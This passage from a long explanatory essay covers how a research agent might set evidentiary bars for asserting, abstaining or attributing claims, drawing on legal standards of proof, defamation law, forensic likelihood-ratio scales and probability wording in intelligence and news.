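| The minister wrote the letter | 0.70 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 1 |
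| The minister wrote it and it went out as an order | 0.42 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 1 |

Abstaining is by far the cheapest choice for both claims, even though the first is more likely than not.

The bars depend heavily on *a*, the cost of abstaining. If readers need an answer before an election tomorrow and *a* doubles to 2, the bars move to 0.8 and 0.4. Once *a* exceeds 3⅓, abstaining is never the best option, so the agent should assert whenever the probability is above two-thirds and deny whenever it is below. As *a* approaches zero, the bars approach 1 and 0. The strict view therefore amounts to believing that abstaining does almost no harm. That may be reasonable for an accusation that nobody has to act on, but it's hard to defend for a claim that a common medicine is contaminated.

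Nobody has reliable estimates of these harms. If the true harm of a false assertion is 20 instead of 10, the correct bar rises from 0.9 to 0.95. That raises the required odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so the evidence has to be about twice as strong. Still, a developer who chooses a bar has in effect chosen a ratio of harms, and writing that ratio down lets other people disagree with it.

### When people respond to the bar

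Kaplow argues that the usual reasoning about errors leaves out the legal system's main purpose, which is to influence what people do before they reach court. A lower standard of proof deters more wrongdoing but also discourages harmless conduct that might look wrong to a court. For example, doctors may avoid high-risk patients if they fear mistaken findings of malpractice. The best standard depends on the size of these effects, which Kaplow thinks have almost nothing to do with the considerations behind the preponderance standard. He even finds plausible settings in which a stricter standard leads to more false convictions.

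He draws a comparison with medicine, where doctors weigh what a treatment would do for people who have the disease and for those who don't. Nobody would say that a surgeon should operate whenever a disease is more likely than not, or that leaving ten sick patients untreated is always better than operating on one healthy one. This criticism applies more to fixed slogans than to the formula above, which already allows the costs to differ from case to case. But the formula does assume that changing the bar doesn't change *p*.

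An agent can safely assume that its evidentiary bar won't affect the evidence about a film's genre, because nobody will change the film to suit a fact-checker. With leaked letters, the bar can affect how many are forged. Suppose that 70% of the letters from one kind of source are genuine, and that an examiner's "probably" has a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds that a letter is genuine are then 7/3 × 4, a probability of 0.90, and an agent might decide to accept such letters. Forgers who learn of this have a reason to produce letters that will earn a "probably". If the genuine share falls to 40%, the same opinion gives a probability of only 0.73. But if the bar is too high, officials who know that agents ignore leaks have less reason to fear them.

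These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how forgers respond to fact-checking agents. But the direction of the effect is easy to predict, and it means a developer can't set the bar for leaks just once from old data.

### Confidence targets for language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same idea to testing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore can't raise its expected score by abstaining, because even a wild guess might earn a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way.

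They propose that each question should state a confidence target, *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* gains on average from answering when

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. For 0.75 it is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

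This is the abstention rule in another form. At a target of 0.9, abstaining loses the 1 point a correct answer would have earned, and a wrong answer scores 10 points less than a correct one. Losses of 1 and 10 give a bar of 0.9, as they did for the minister.

Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty might reflect likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. For a test, they say, the confidence targets can be somewhat arbitrary or even random, as long as the instructions state them. One model can then be the best at every target, whereas an unstated target forces developers to guess how cautious the model should be. A deployed agent's target can't be set so arbitrarily, because its mistakes harm real people and someone has to choose the target on their behalf.

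Both the test and the legal formula also assume that the decision-maker knows *p*. Linna and Linna doubt that language models' estimates of their own certainty are accurate enough for applying a burden of proof, which can be tested by measuring how accurate those estimates are.

### High probability without proof

A deeper objection is that even a correct probability above the bar may not amount to proof. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave the best-known example in 1977. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. Nobody issued tickets, and no witness can say who paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this person did not pay is 0.501, so the organisers have met the civil standard.

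If knowing that 501 of the 1,000 spectators didn't pay is enough to win a claim against one of them, the organisers can sue all 1,000 on the same evidence and win every time, including against the 499 who paid. If the court rejects every claim, 501 gatecrashers escape liability. When both errors are equally bad, holding everyone liable is the better choice under the formula because it produces two fewer mistakes, a result most people find outrageous.

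Raising the bar doesn't solve the problem. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard kill a guard, and nobody knows which one took no part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the judges' average threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, yet few people would convict one picked at random.

The puzzle is sharper because courts accept evidence that seems weaker. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, imagine a witness who says a Blue Bus Company bus caused an accident and who is right about 70% of the time in such matters. A court can rely on this witness. But in a well-known version of the case, the only evidence is that the company owns 80% of the town's buses, and most people think the claim should fail.

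One explanation is that a belief should be sensitive to the facts, meaning that the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, but the Blue Bus Company's share of the town's buses would have been the same. Likewise, the head count at the rodeo would have been almost identical if this one spectator had paid.

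Enoch and colleagues justify the rule by its incentives, in an argument similar to Kaplow's, and don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. If a court will hold every spectator liable based on the head count, nobody gains by paying at the gate.

Some defenders of probability reply that likelihood ratios already capture the point. If the organisers would have the same head count whether or not this spectator paid, the count has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence against this spectator. A court could require a high likelihood ratio as well as a high probability. But probabilists disagree about what the ratio is in this case. The legal scholar Christian Dahlman argues that it is well above 1 on plausible assumptions.

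Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, appeals to normic support. Evidence gives a claim normic support if it would be less normal, in the sense of needing more explanation, for the evidence to be true and the claim false than for both to be true. If the witness is wrong about the bus, there must be some explanation, such as a lie or poor light, but if the spectator did pay, no explanation is needed, since 499 people did.

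Di Bello objects that requiring normic support may rule out too much evidence. Smith holds that a "cold hit", where police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, lacks normic support. Di Bello argues that if this is right, virtually no other evidence used at trial has it either. Requiring normic support can also favour the less accurate method. A person who trusts a fairly good witness over a much better statistic will make more mistakes, even if each one has an interesting explanation.

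The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo reject probability thresholds. Under their theory, called relative plausibility, the side whose version of events best explains the evidence should win. The rodeo organisers cannot explain how this spectator got in and have only a statistic about the whole crowd.

The best available story can still be improbable. In the example of the minister's letter, the probability is 0.42 that the minister wrote it and it went out as an order, 0.28 that the minister wrote it but it never went out as an order, and 0.30 that somebody else wrote it. The first story is more probable than either of the others, but it is still more likely to be false than true. The legal scholar Edward Cheng has proposed a probabilistic version of the comparison, in which the plaintiff's story must be more probable than each rival. It has the same weakness if the rivals split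 the remaining probability between them.

Other probabilists accept the uncomfortable verdicts and regard the preference for witnesses as a bias, since eyewitnesses are often unreliable and statistics could make trials more accurate. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, argues that epistemic concerns other than accuracy don't clearly show that statistics are insufficient to establish legal responsibility. Ross points out that anyone can treat a witness statistically too, by asking how often comparable witnesses are wrong, and that the literature has no clear account of what makes evidence statistical.

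The legal scholar David Kaye gave a more cautious reply in 1979. When a party offers only a statistic, he argued, the lack of other evidence is itself suspicious and should lower the probability that the party's claim is true. This argument works poorly for the rodeo, where nobody could have obtained better evidence, but it suits cases in which someone could have looked further and didn't.

### A source with a good record

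An agent can easily end up in the same position as the rodeo organisers. Suppose a website has published 100 leaked documents, and 95 were genuine. It now publishes the minister's letter, and the agent knows nothing else about the letter. The probability that it is genuine seems to be 0.95, which clears a bar of 0.9. Should the agent call it genuine?

Whether the agent's belief passes the sensitivity test depends on how the website earned its record. If the site publishes everything it receives and its suppliers happen to send mostly genuine documents, it would have published this letter even if it were forged. The agent would still have believed it, so the belief fails the test. Suppose instead that half of what the site receives is forged, and its editors publish every genuine document but catch 19 of every 20 forgeries. About 95% of what it publishes is again genuine, but the editors would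 probably have rejected the letter had it been forged. Their decision to publish has a likelihood ratio of 20, compared with 1 for the site that publishes everything.

Normic support divides the cases the same way. A forgery that gets past careful editors needs an explanation, such as an unusually skilled forger or a skipped check, but a forgery on a site that publishes everything does not, because five of the site's first hundred documents were forged.

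Under relative plausibility, the agent would compare the story that an official leaked a real letter with the story that somebody planted a fake. The site's record makes the first story more credible in general but explains nothing about this letter. To compare the two properly, the agent would have to ask which better accounts for the letterhead, the timing and the choice of company.

A strict probabilist would accept the letter in both cases and expect to be wrong five times in a hundred. But they should still ask whether 95% is the right figure. If only three of the site's six earlier handwritten letters were genuine, its record for documents like this one is 50%, though the sample is very small. Forgers also have a particular reason to send their work to a site that agents trust automatically.

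The sensitivity test is probably the most useful of the three to an agent, because the agent can check whether the evidence would have looked different if the letter were forged. It can treat the site's record as prior odds and then look for at least one piece of evidence about the letter itself. For a low-stakes claim, such as a film's genre on a site that is right 95% of the time, the record alone is enough, since further checks would add work and prevent little harm. The rodeo verdict seems outrageous largely because the court penalizes a particular person, and an accusation against a minister does that too.

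### What courts can't do

Unlike a court, an agent can abstain or keep searching. Baroness Hale said in *In re B* that a judge "is not allowed to sit on the fence". Suppose an agent is 70% sure that the minister wrote the letter and the costs are those given above, so abstaining now costs 1. A further search would cost 0.2 and has a 30% chance of finding a record that settles the question. Searching and then abstaining if nothing turns up has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.9, slightly less than abstaining now. Courts apply their standards to a finished body of evidence, so an agent that borrows those standards needs a separate rule for when to stop searching.

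An agent can also correct itself. In *Addington*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted a standard below reasonable doubt partly because doctors, family and friends would have continuing opportunities to get a wrongful commitment reversed. A prompt correction similarly reduces the harm from a false verdict, but only for readers who come back and see the correction.

In other ways an agent is worse placed than a court. The parties to a trial can challenge each other's evidence, and Linna and Linna treat this as a cornerstone of fairness. Nobody represents the minister while an agent searches, so the agent has to look for the evidence a good defence lawyer would bring, such as a diary showing that the minister was abroad that day. It also can't order the treasury to open its files, though it can leave the claim unresolved and check again when the annual accounts come out.

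## The case for reporting the evidence and leaving the verdict to the reader

In court, witnesses supply evidence, and the judge or jury weighs it against the standard of proof. An agent could likewise report the evidence on a claim and let readers decide, so it would need no threshold for calling the claim true or false. Reporters and encyclopaedia editors do something like this when they say who asserts a claim and how firmly. Forensic scientists in much of Europe also leave the decision to others, but they state how strongly their findings favour one account over another.

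### Saying who says so

Wikipedia's editors handle many disputes without deciding who is right. Under the site's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that a reliable source has published the material, and an editor's own certainty is no substitute. For years the policy's opening line put the threshold at "verifiability, not truth". If a statement is an opinion, or reliable sources seriously contest it, the article should say in the same sentence who holds that view.

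Attribution can also mislead. Wikipedia's guidance on citing sources gives the example of a sentence that attributes the fact that the sun will set this evening to *The New York Times*, which wrongly implies that only that newspaper says so. Editors should therefore state uncontested facts without attribution, but they have to judge which facts are uncontested, so leaving the verdict to the reader still requires some evidentiary threshold.

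The news agency Reuters tells its journalists to give a source for every statement unless it is an established fact or clearly in the public domain. It also tells them to prefer named sources and to describe unnamed ones as precisely as they can. Readers can judge a claim much better when it is attributed to "a treasury official who saw the letter" than when it is attributed to "sources".

An agent that followed these rules would write that a newspaper called the letter attributed to the minister apparently genuine, that a handwriting examiner thinks the minister probably wrote it, and that nobody has produced the original. All of that is true, and the agent hasn't taken a side on whether the letter is genuine.

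Wikipedia is much stricter about living people, though. Editors must immediately remove contentious material about them that has no source or a poor one. An allegation against a public figure belongs in an article only if multiple reliable sources have documented it, and the article must then present it as an allegation. Editors would leave out the accusation against the minister because only one newspaper has reported it. So Wikipedia does set a threshold for accusations, but editors use it to decide whether to repeat them, not whether they are true.

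### Why "X says" is no defence

Defamation law gives a reason for that caution. Under the "repetition rule", defendants who repeated someone else's charge have to show that the charge itself is substantially true, not just that someone else made it. The *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013) describe this as a long-standing rule of English common law, which the Act's defence of truth preserves.

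In an 1868 case, the defendant had said there was a rumour that the chairman of a railway company had failed, which would explain a fall in its shares. The rumour's existence was no defence. Lord Justice Greer restated the point in *Cookson v Harewood* (1932): "you have to prove that the subject matter of the rumour is true". Adding "alleged" or "claimed" is unlikely to help either, according to *One-all at half-time in Mike Ashley v Times Newspapers Ltd*, a commentary on a libel case by the law firm Jaffa Law. A newspaper that reports an accusation will often give it more credibility and a wider audience than it had before.

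The easiest claim to make about the minister's letter is that a newspaper reported on it. But if a research agent uses that claim to pass on the accusation, whoever publishes the agent's report may have to prove that the minister ordered the payment.

Careful wording can still help by changing what is alleged. According to the legal database CaseMine, the Court of Appeal confirmed in *Hemming v Poulton* (2025), a former MP's libel claim against a journalist, that context and tone can reduce an allegation of guilt to something weaker. A publisher who conveys only that there are grounds to investigate the minister has a less serious allegation to defend, but adding "according to the newspaper" isn't enough by itself to make the allegation less serious.

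### The exception for neutral reporting

American law has a narrow exception, from the Second Circuit's *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). In 1972 the editor of an Audubon Society journal wrote that any "scientist" who cited its bird counts to show that birds were thriving despite the pesticide DDT was either being paid to lie or parroting something he knew little about. The editor named nobody, but a *New York Times* reporter pressed him and obtained five names. The reporter reached three of the scientists and printed the accusation with their denials. Three of the five sued, and a jury awarded them $61,000 in total.

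The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the award. It held that when a responsible, prominent organisation makes serious charges against a public figure, the press may report them accurately and disinterestedly, even if the reporter doubts them. "What is newsworthy about such accusations is that they were made," the court wrote. A publisher who endorses the charges or distorts them loses this protection.

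The *Defamation Act 2013* makes a similar exception in English law for accurate and impartial reports of a dispute involving the claimant. When deciding whether it was reasonable to publish such a report, a court must disregard the publisher's failure to verify the allegation.

American courts disagree about whether the exception exists. *The Neutral Reportage Doctrine* (Sosner and Freeman, 2018) cites a 2006 survey that found seventeen jurisdictions accepting some version of it and thirteen rejecting it. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected it in 2004, in a case about a newspaper's report of a local councillor's lurid accusations against two colleagues. The newspaper could claim a separate privilege for reporting what the councillor said inside the council chamber, but not for what he said outside it.

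Sosner and Freeman also point out that when a reporter in the United States repeats an accusation and honestly tells readers that no evidence supports it, the warning helps a public figure prove libel. The public figure must show that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. An agent that prints its doubts beside every allegation would routinely produce this kind of evidence. Attributing an allegation and adding a warning is therefore legally less safe than it looks, but the agent should still print its doubts because readers are worse off without them.

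The minister's letter doesn't fit the exception well. Nobody knows who put the scan online, so no responsible organisation is making the charge, and an anonymous upload is hardly a dispute between two parties. If the national auditor publicly accused the minister and the minister denied it, an agent could report both the accusation and the denial. It would have to be careful about adding that the handwriting evidence favours the auditor, because a court might treat that as endorsing the charge.

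The *Edwards* case also shows how a question can lead to an accusation. The editor named the five scientists only after the reporter asked. Similarly, a user who asks an agent which officials are behind a missing payment invites it to turn a general suspicion into a charge against particular people.

Some readers will take any attributed accusation as an endorsement, and the repetition rule partly reflects that worry. The usual reply is that a report can include the denial and describe the evidence alongside the accusation, as the *Times* article included the scientists' denials. That helps only until somebody rewrites the report and drops the hedges and denials, which can happen. When an accusation against a named person is thinly sourced, leaving it out, as Wikipedia does, seems better than any wording.

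### Reporting the strength of the evidence

Attribution identifies who holds a view but doesn't show how good their evidence is. Forensic scientists have worked out a way to report the quality of evidence without saying who is right. The 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) covers every forensic discipline.

An examiner who follows it begins with at least two competing propositions, usually one from each side of the case. For the minister's letter, these might be "the minister wrote it" and "somebody else wrote it". Where possible, the examiner estimates in advance how probable various findings would be under each proposition, so that the results can't influence the estimates. The examiner then examines the evidence and reports the likelihood ratio for the first proposition over the second.

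The report must not give the probability that the minister wrote the letter, because that also depends on the prior odds, which are for the court to decide. If nobody can formulate an alternative proposition, the examiner should say that they cannot assess the value of the findings.

The choice of alternative can matter more than anything the examiner sees on the page. Suppose the observed features would appear with probability 0.8 if the minister wrote the letter, 0.02 if another official wrote it in their own handwriting, and 0.4 if a skilled forger copied the minister's writing. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.02 = 40 against the other official, but only 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 against the forger, who is usually the alternative that matters for a leaked letter. These invented figures show why an agent should never quote an examiner's conclusion without its alternative.

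ENFSI offers a scale for turning likelihood ratios into words. The Forensic Science Regulator, which sets standards for England and Wales, published a different scale in *Forensic science activities* (2026).

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first proposition over the other | Forensic Science Regulator: the observations are... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ENFSI); about 1–3 (Regulator) | None | no more probable |
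| 2–10 (ENFSI); about 3–10 (Regulator) | Weak | slightly more probable |
| 10–100 | Moderate | more probable |
| 100–1,000 | Moderately strong | much more probable |
| 1,000–10,000 | Strong | very much more probable |
| 10,000–1,000,000 | Very strong | not on the scale |
| Over 1,000,000 | Extremely strong | not on the scale |

None of these phrases indicates whether a proposition is probably true. The minister's letter could have only "weak support" and still very likely be genuine, if most similar letters are. A ratio of 1,000 just reaches "strong support", but if only one similar letter in 10,000 were genuine, this one would have about a 9% chance of being genuine. The Regulator wants experts to include a paragraph in their reports warning readers not to mistake these phrases for probabilities.

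### Words that don't convert back into numbers

ENFSI expects examiners to settle on the likelihood ratio first and then choose the words to describe it. Where no data exist, they may base the probabilities on experience, as long as they can justify them. The Regulator is more cautious, saying in its guidance that experts who rely on experience alone should use the verbal scale without a number. The Regulator also calls it illogical to work back from the words to a likelihood ratio.

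Handwriting examiners often have to rely on experience, so their reports may not contain the number an agent needs to apply Bayes' rule. If an agent reads "probably wrote it" and multiplies the prior odds by 4, it has made up the 4. It can still do the calculation, provided it presents the figure as its own assumption and checks whether a different one would change the answer.

American wording is less settled. OSAC, a US body that develops forensic standards, has proposed a *Standard for the Expression of Source Opinions in Forensic Document Examination* (2024). Examiners who adopt it would stop saying how strongly they believe a proposition and would instead write, for example, that "the findings provide moderate support for proposition X relative to proposition Y". The scale has four levels of support in each direction (limited, moderate, strong and extremely strong), with "equal support"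 in the middle.

A laboratory can define these levels by likelihood ratios, as ENFSI does, or by how certain the examiner feels and how many limitations the examination had. "Strong support" may therefore mean different things at different laboratories. OSAC acknowledges that nobody has tested the verbal scales for accuracy, repeatability or reproducibility.

Readers can even mistake which proposition the evidence favours. ENFSI warns that people may take "weak support" for a proposition to mean support for the opposite one, which psychologists call the weak evidence effect. If the examiner reports weak support for the minister's authorship, a reader may conclude that the letter is probably forged, although the findings slightly favour the view that it is genuine. OSAC's *Standard for the Expression of Conclusions in Forensic Document Examination* (2022), an earlier draft, addressed this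 by splitting the statement into two parts, first that the findings provide more support for X than for Y, and then that this support is limited.

Defenders of the forensic approach can add the number, the alternative and the full scale, as ENFSI and the Regulator recommend. This probably helps, but researchers have not established which format lay readers understand best. Unlike a written report, an agent can also ask the reader what they took the phrase to mean and correct any misunderstanding.

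The US Department of Justice uses a mixture of support and verdicts. Under the Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for Forensic Document Examination* (2021), its examiners choose among five conclusions about handwriting:

- source identification
- support for common source
- inconclusive
- support for different sources
- source exclusion

"Support for common source" means that the same person may have written both samples. The support can range from limited to strong, and the examiner must explain what prevented an identification. "Source identification" means that, in the examiner's opinion, the chance that a different person wrote the questioned sample is small enough to ignore. This is a verdict on who wrote the sample, so the examiner needs a threshold for reaching it.

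The department forbids its examiners to claim "100% certainty" or a zero error rate, or to cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of accuracy. They may give a numerical probability only if they have relevant data. An agent could adopt most of these rules unchanged. It could also follow the Regulator's advice not to write that findings are "consistent with" one side's account when nobody has put forward another, because the findings may be just as consistent with the opposite account.

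### When a witness moves the bar

An examiner who reports "identification" has applied a threshold that the court can't see. In *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value...*, Thompson (2023) modelled the effects of changing that threshold.

The model uses data from a large study of fingerprint examiners. It measures the similarity between two prints in standard deviations above the average for prints from different fingers. On that scale, prints from the same finger average 3.52 and vary more than prints from different fingers. The examiners in the study behaved as if they reported an identification above 2.97, an exclusion below 1.21, and "inconclusive" in between.

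For a threshold *t*, the likelihood ratio of a reported identification is

P(similarity > *t* if same finger) ÷ P(similarity > *t* if different fingers)

At a threshold of 2.97, the likelihood ratio for an identification is about 500. If the examiner lowers the threshold to 2.75, the ratio falls to about 250, and at 2.0 it is only 39. Lowering the threshold adds some correct identifications, but most same-finger pairs were already above it. False identifications are extremely rare at first, and their number grows by a much larger factor. If the prior probability of a match is 10%, an identification at the original threshold raises it to 98% and one at 2.0 raises it to only 81%, but the examiner reports both with the same word.

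Thompson then put the examiner into a simplified legal system with one eyewitness, who picks out 80% of guilty suspects and 30% of innocent ones. If the eyewitness and the examiner both identify the suspect, the court convicts. If the eyewitness identifies the suspect but the examiner reports "inconclusive", the court convicts half the time. In all other cases it acquits. A correct verdict scores +1, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. The last three columns show the average score per 100 cases. The exclusion threshold moves down along with the identification threshold.

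| Identification threshold | Guilty convicted | Innocent convicted | Score, 10% guilty | Score, 50% guilty | Score, 90% guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 53.2% | 0.61% | 85 | 50 | 15 |
| 3.00 | 62.4% | 1.61% | 77 | 54 | 31 |
| 2.50 | 69.6% | 3.48% | 59 | 50 | 41 |
| 1.75 | 76.4% | 8.10% | 15 | 32 | 49 |

When 90% of suspects are guilty, the lowest threshold gives the best score, even though it leads to more than thirteen times as many convictions of innocent people as the highest. The best threshold changes between columns only because the prior odds change; each type of error is weighted the same throughout. When a suspect is already likely to be guilty, it takes less forensic evidence to reach the same probability of guilt. Somebody should take the prior odds into account, but Thompson argues that it shouldn't be the examiner.

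A forensic examiner's job is to draw conclusions from the physical evidence. Examiners learn about the rest of a case mainly from police and prosecutors, whose account may be incomplete or slanted. If a confession sways an examiner's judgment of a fingerprint, the jury may count the confession twice, once directly and once through the fingerprint evidence. The examiner may then be right more often while the court is right less often, which Thompson and others call the "criminalist's paradox". Examiners who still adjust their thresholds because of other evidence in the case should at least disclose it.

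The model is deliberately crude, and Thompson doesn't offer its conviction rates as estimates of real ones. Its court also treats every identification alike, so only the examiner can adjust for the prior odds. A court that received the likelihood ratio could adjust for them itself. But the fall in the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on the legal system, and Thompson shows that it occurs whenever the threshold lies between two overlapping normal distributions.

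The same reasoning counts against letting a witness adjust the threshold to the stakes. Suppose an examiner requires more similarity to identify a minister than to identify a clerk. "Identified" then means stronger evidence in the minister's case, and "inconclusive" hides some findings the court would have wanted to know about. If the court also demands more proof because the accused is a minister, the examiner and the court have both adjusted for the same stakes.

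Reporting likelihood ratios removes the examiner's threshold but not the examiner's bias. An examiner who has heard about a confession may still estimate a higher ratio. Critics also object that nobody has properly validated examiners' probability estimates. Thompson accepts this, but points out that the American categories rest on the same unvalidated judgements and tend to hide the uncertainty.

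### Is an agent a witness or a judge?

The forensic division of labour works because the judge has heard the other witnesses, while the examiner has seen only the handwriting. An agent, however, often knows more than the person asking. It may have read forty documents about the minister's letter when that person has read none, so the person is badly placed to supply the prior odds.

Many agents both report the evidence and choose a verdict, and developers can separate these jobs inside the system. One component could compare the handwriting, or read the examiner's report, and return a likelihood ratio along with the alternative hypothesis used to calculate it. A second could combine that ratio with the other evidence and the prior odds. Only the component that chooses the verdict would need information about the stakes.

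Thompson's test for what an examiner should see would suit the handwriting component. Information is relevant to its task only if it changes the probability of the findings under one of the propositions. If the minister had injured a hand that week, the component would need that information, because an injury changes how the minister's genuine writing would look. It doesn't need colleagues' opinions that the minister is corrupt, or a newspaper's claim that the letter is genuine.

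The most common complaint about leaving the verdict to readers is that they asked a question and want an answer. An agent can partly address this by showing how the answer depends on the prior odds. If it assumes that the examiner's opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, it could report that the letter is 31% likely to be genuine if one in ten such letters is, 80% likely if half are, and 90% likely if seven in ten are. Readers who know something about the source can choose among these priors, and others can at least see that the disagreement is about which prior to use.

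This works when a reader cares enough about a question to read three figures, but not for a label on a social media post, which has room for a word or two, or for a research report with several hundred factual sentences. The agent can't attach a likelihood ratio to every sentence, so it has to decide which claims to state plainly, which to attribute and which to leave out. If it writes on page 12 that "the minister ordered the payment", it has decided the question for most readers, because few will go back to the evidence.

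## How much a hedged news report proves

Research reports often rely on news stories, where reporters use hedges such as "appears" or "reportedly" to limit how far they commit to a claim. An agent that reads every hedge as a sign of doubt will misjudge many stories, because reporters also hedge to show where a claim came from, to admit what they haven't checked and to avoid being sued.

### Four kinds of hedge

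Suppose the newspaper follows up its story about the minister's letter with this paragraph:

> The minister allegedly ordered the payment, according to two treasury officials. The money may have gone to a relative's company. The newspaper could not independently verify the letter.

It contains four different hedges.

| Hedge | Wording | What a verifier learns | What to look for next |
|---|---|---|---|
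| Doubt about the fact | "may have gone" | The reporter has some reason to believe this, but not enough to state it | The reason |
| Reliance on a source | "according to two treasury officials" | Where the claim came from | How the officials know, and whether each knows separately |
| A limit on checking | "could not independently verify" | The newspaper's own work adds little on this point | Someone able to check |
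| Legal caution | "allegedly" | Somebody has made an accusation, probably without a court ruling on it yet | A charge, a denial or a judgment |

Only "may have" directly expresses the reporter's doubt, and it fits almost any probability above zero. In the newspaper's first story, "appears" is the same kind of hedge, unless the reporter was passing on the handwriting examiner's opinion. In that case, it attributes the claim to an unnamed source.

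A reporter who writes "according to" may have no doubt about the claim. "Prices rose 4% last year, according to the national statistics office" is about as reliable as economic news gets. The strength of the two treasury officials' claim depends on how they know it. If both heard the story at the same meeting, their accounts are little stronger as evidence than one official's.

A newspaper with no reporters in a war zone will write that it "could not independently verify" a claim whether the claim is true or false, so the phrase should hardly change the probability an agent assigns to the claim. An agent can easily mistake it for evidence against the claim. The phrase counts against the claim if the reporters searched somewhere that would probably have held proof.

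"Alleged" mostly reflects the stage of a legal case. A newspaper may write about an "alleged" attacker whom a crowd filmed, then drop the word on the day of the conviction, although the evidence hasn't changed since the day before.

A hedge covers only part of a story. In "the minister, who allegedly took bribes, opened a bridge on Tuesday", "allegedly" applies only to the bribes, and the bridge opening is stated as fact. When an agent splits a story into single claims, it should attach each hedge only to the claim it limits.

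### Turning a hedge into a number

An agent that compares probabilities with a threshold needs a number, and people disagree about what probability "likely" means. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. The average answer for "likely" was 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. For "unlikely", the standard deviation was 21 points. Three-quarters of the participants had some access to the official meanings while they answered.

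How readers interpret a hedge also depends on the subject. In earlier research with sentences from the UN climate panel, the average reader took "likely" to mean a 54% probability, although the panel uses the word for probabilities above 66%.

Intelligence services have worried about this for decades. The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* discusses an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility". It argues that the drafters had a duty to decide how likely an attack was and then choose words that conveyed exactly that.

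The US and UK governments now publish scales that match words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. The US scale is in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive also known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. The UK scale, called the "probability yardstick", is in the government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

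| US term | Probability | UK term | Probability (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
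| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to under 100% |

An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note in *Behavioral Science & Policy* that the keys matching such phrases to probabilities vary greatly between organisations and that few have been tested empirically.

Both governments also separate how likely something is from how good the evidence is. The UK government rates confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. Confidence labels also need definitions. The National Intelligence University lists the flawed October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons among those that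 used such labels without defining them.

A key to what probability phrases mean helps only if people see it. Wintle and colleagues also asked readers to give a range of probabilities for each phrase. With no key, the readers' ranges overlapped the official ones by an average of 32%. A link to the full table raised this only to 39%, and fewer than half of the people given the link clicked on it. Putting the numbers in brackets right after the words raised the overlap to 66%. A research agent that writes "likely" should therefore print the probability range next to the word.

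Writers can also ignore a key. A former analyst estimates in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the American scale.

Newspapers usually don't define the hedges they use. One reporter's "likely" may mean 60% and another's 90%, and an editor may have added the word to soften a headline. The most common news hedges, "may", "might" and "could", have no range on either government's scale. The UK guidance warns analysts against sentences such as "Y might happen", which hint at a judgement without making it clear.

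Even if an agent knew the probability the reporter had in mind, it would still need the reporter's prior odds to work out the likelihood ratio that Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the reporter thinks the letter is 70% likely to be genuine, which is odds of 7 to 3. If the reporter started from even odds, the reporter's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. If the reporter started from odds of 1 to 4, the ratio is about 9.3. An agent that multiplies its own prior odds by 7/3 is implicitly assuming that the reporter started from even odds.

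The newspaper's record is a better guide. Suppose its reporters used "appears genuine" for 60 of every 100 letters that proved genuine and 15 of every 100 that proved forged. The phrase then has a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 15 = 4. That figure would apply only to that phrase in that newspaper, and it could change under a new editor.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) compared the numbers 19 language models gave for eleven expressions of likelihood with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them somewhat higher numbers. The widest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average for "possible" combines some people who take it to mean nearly zero with others who take it to mean nearly 50%.

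Petridis and colleagues also cite research in which models assigned a higher probability to the same word, such as "likely", when their prior for the statement it was attached to was already high. This effect was much larger than in people. An agent that does this would count its prior twice, once when it interprets "likely" and again when it applies Bayes' rule.

### When a model rewrites the hedge

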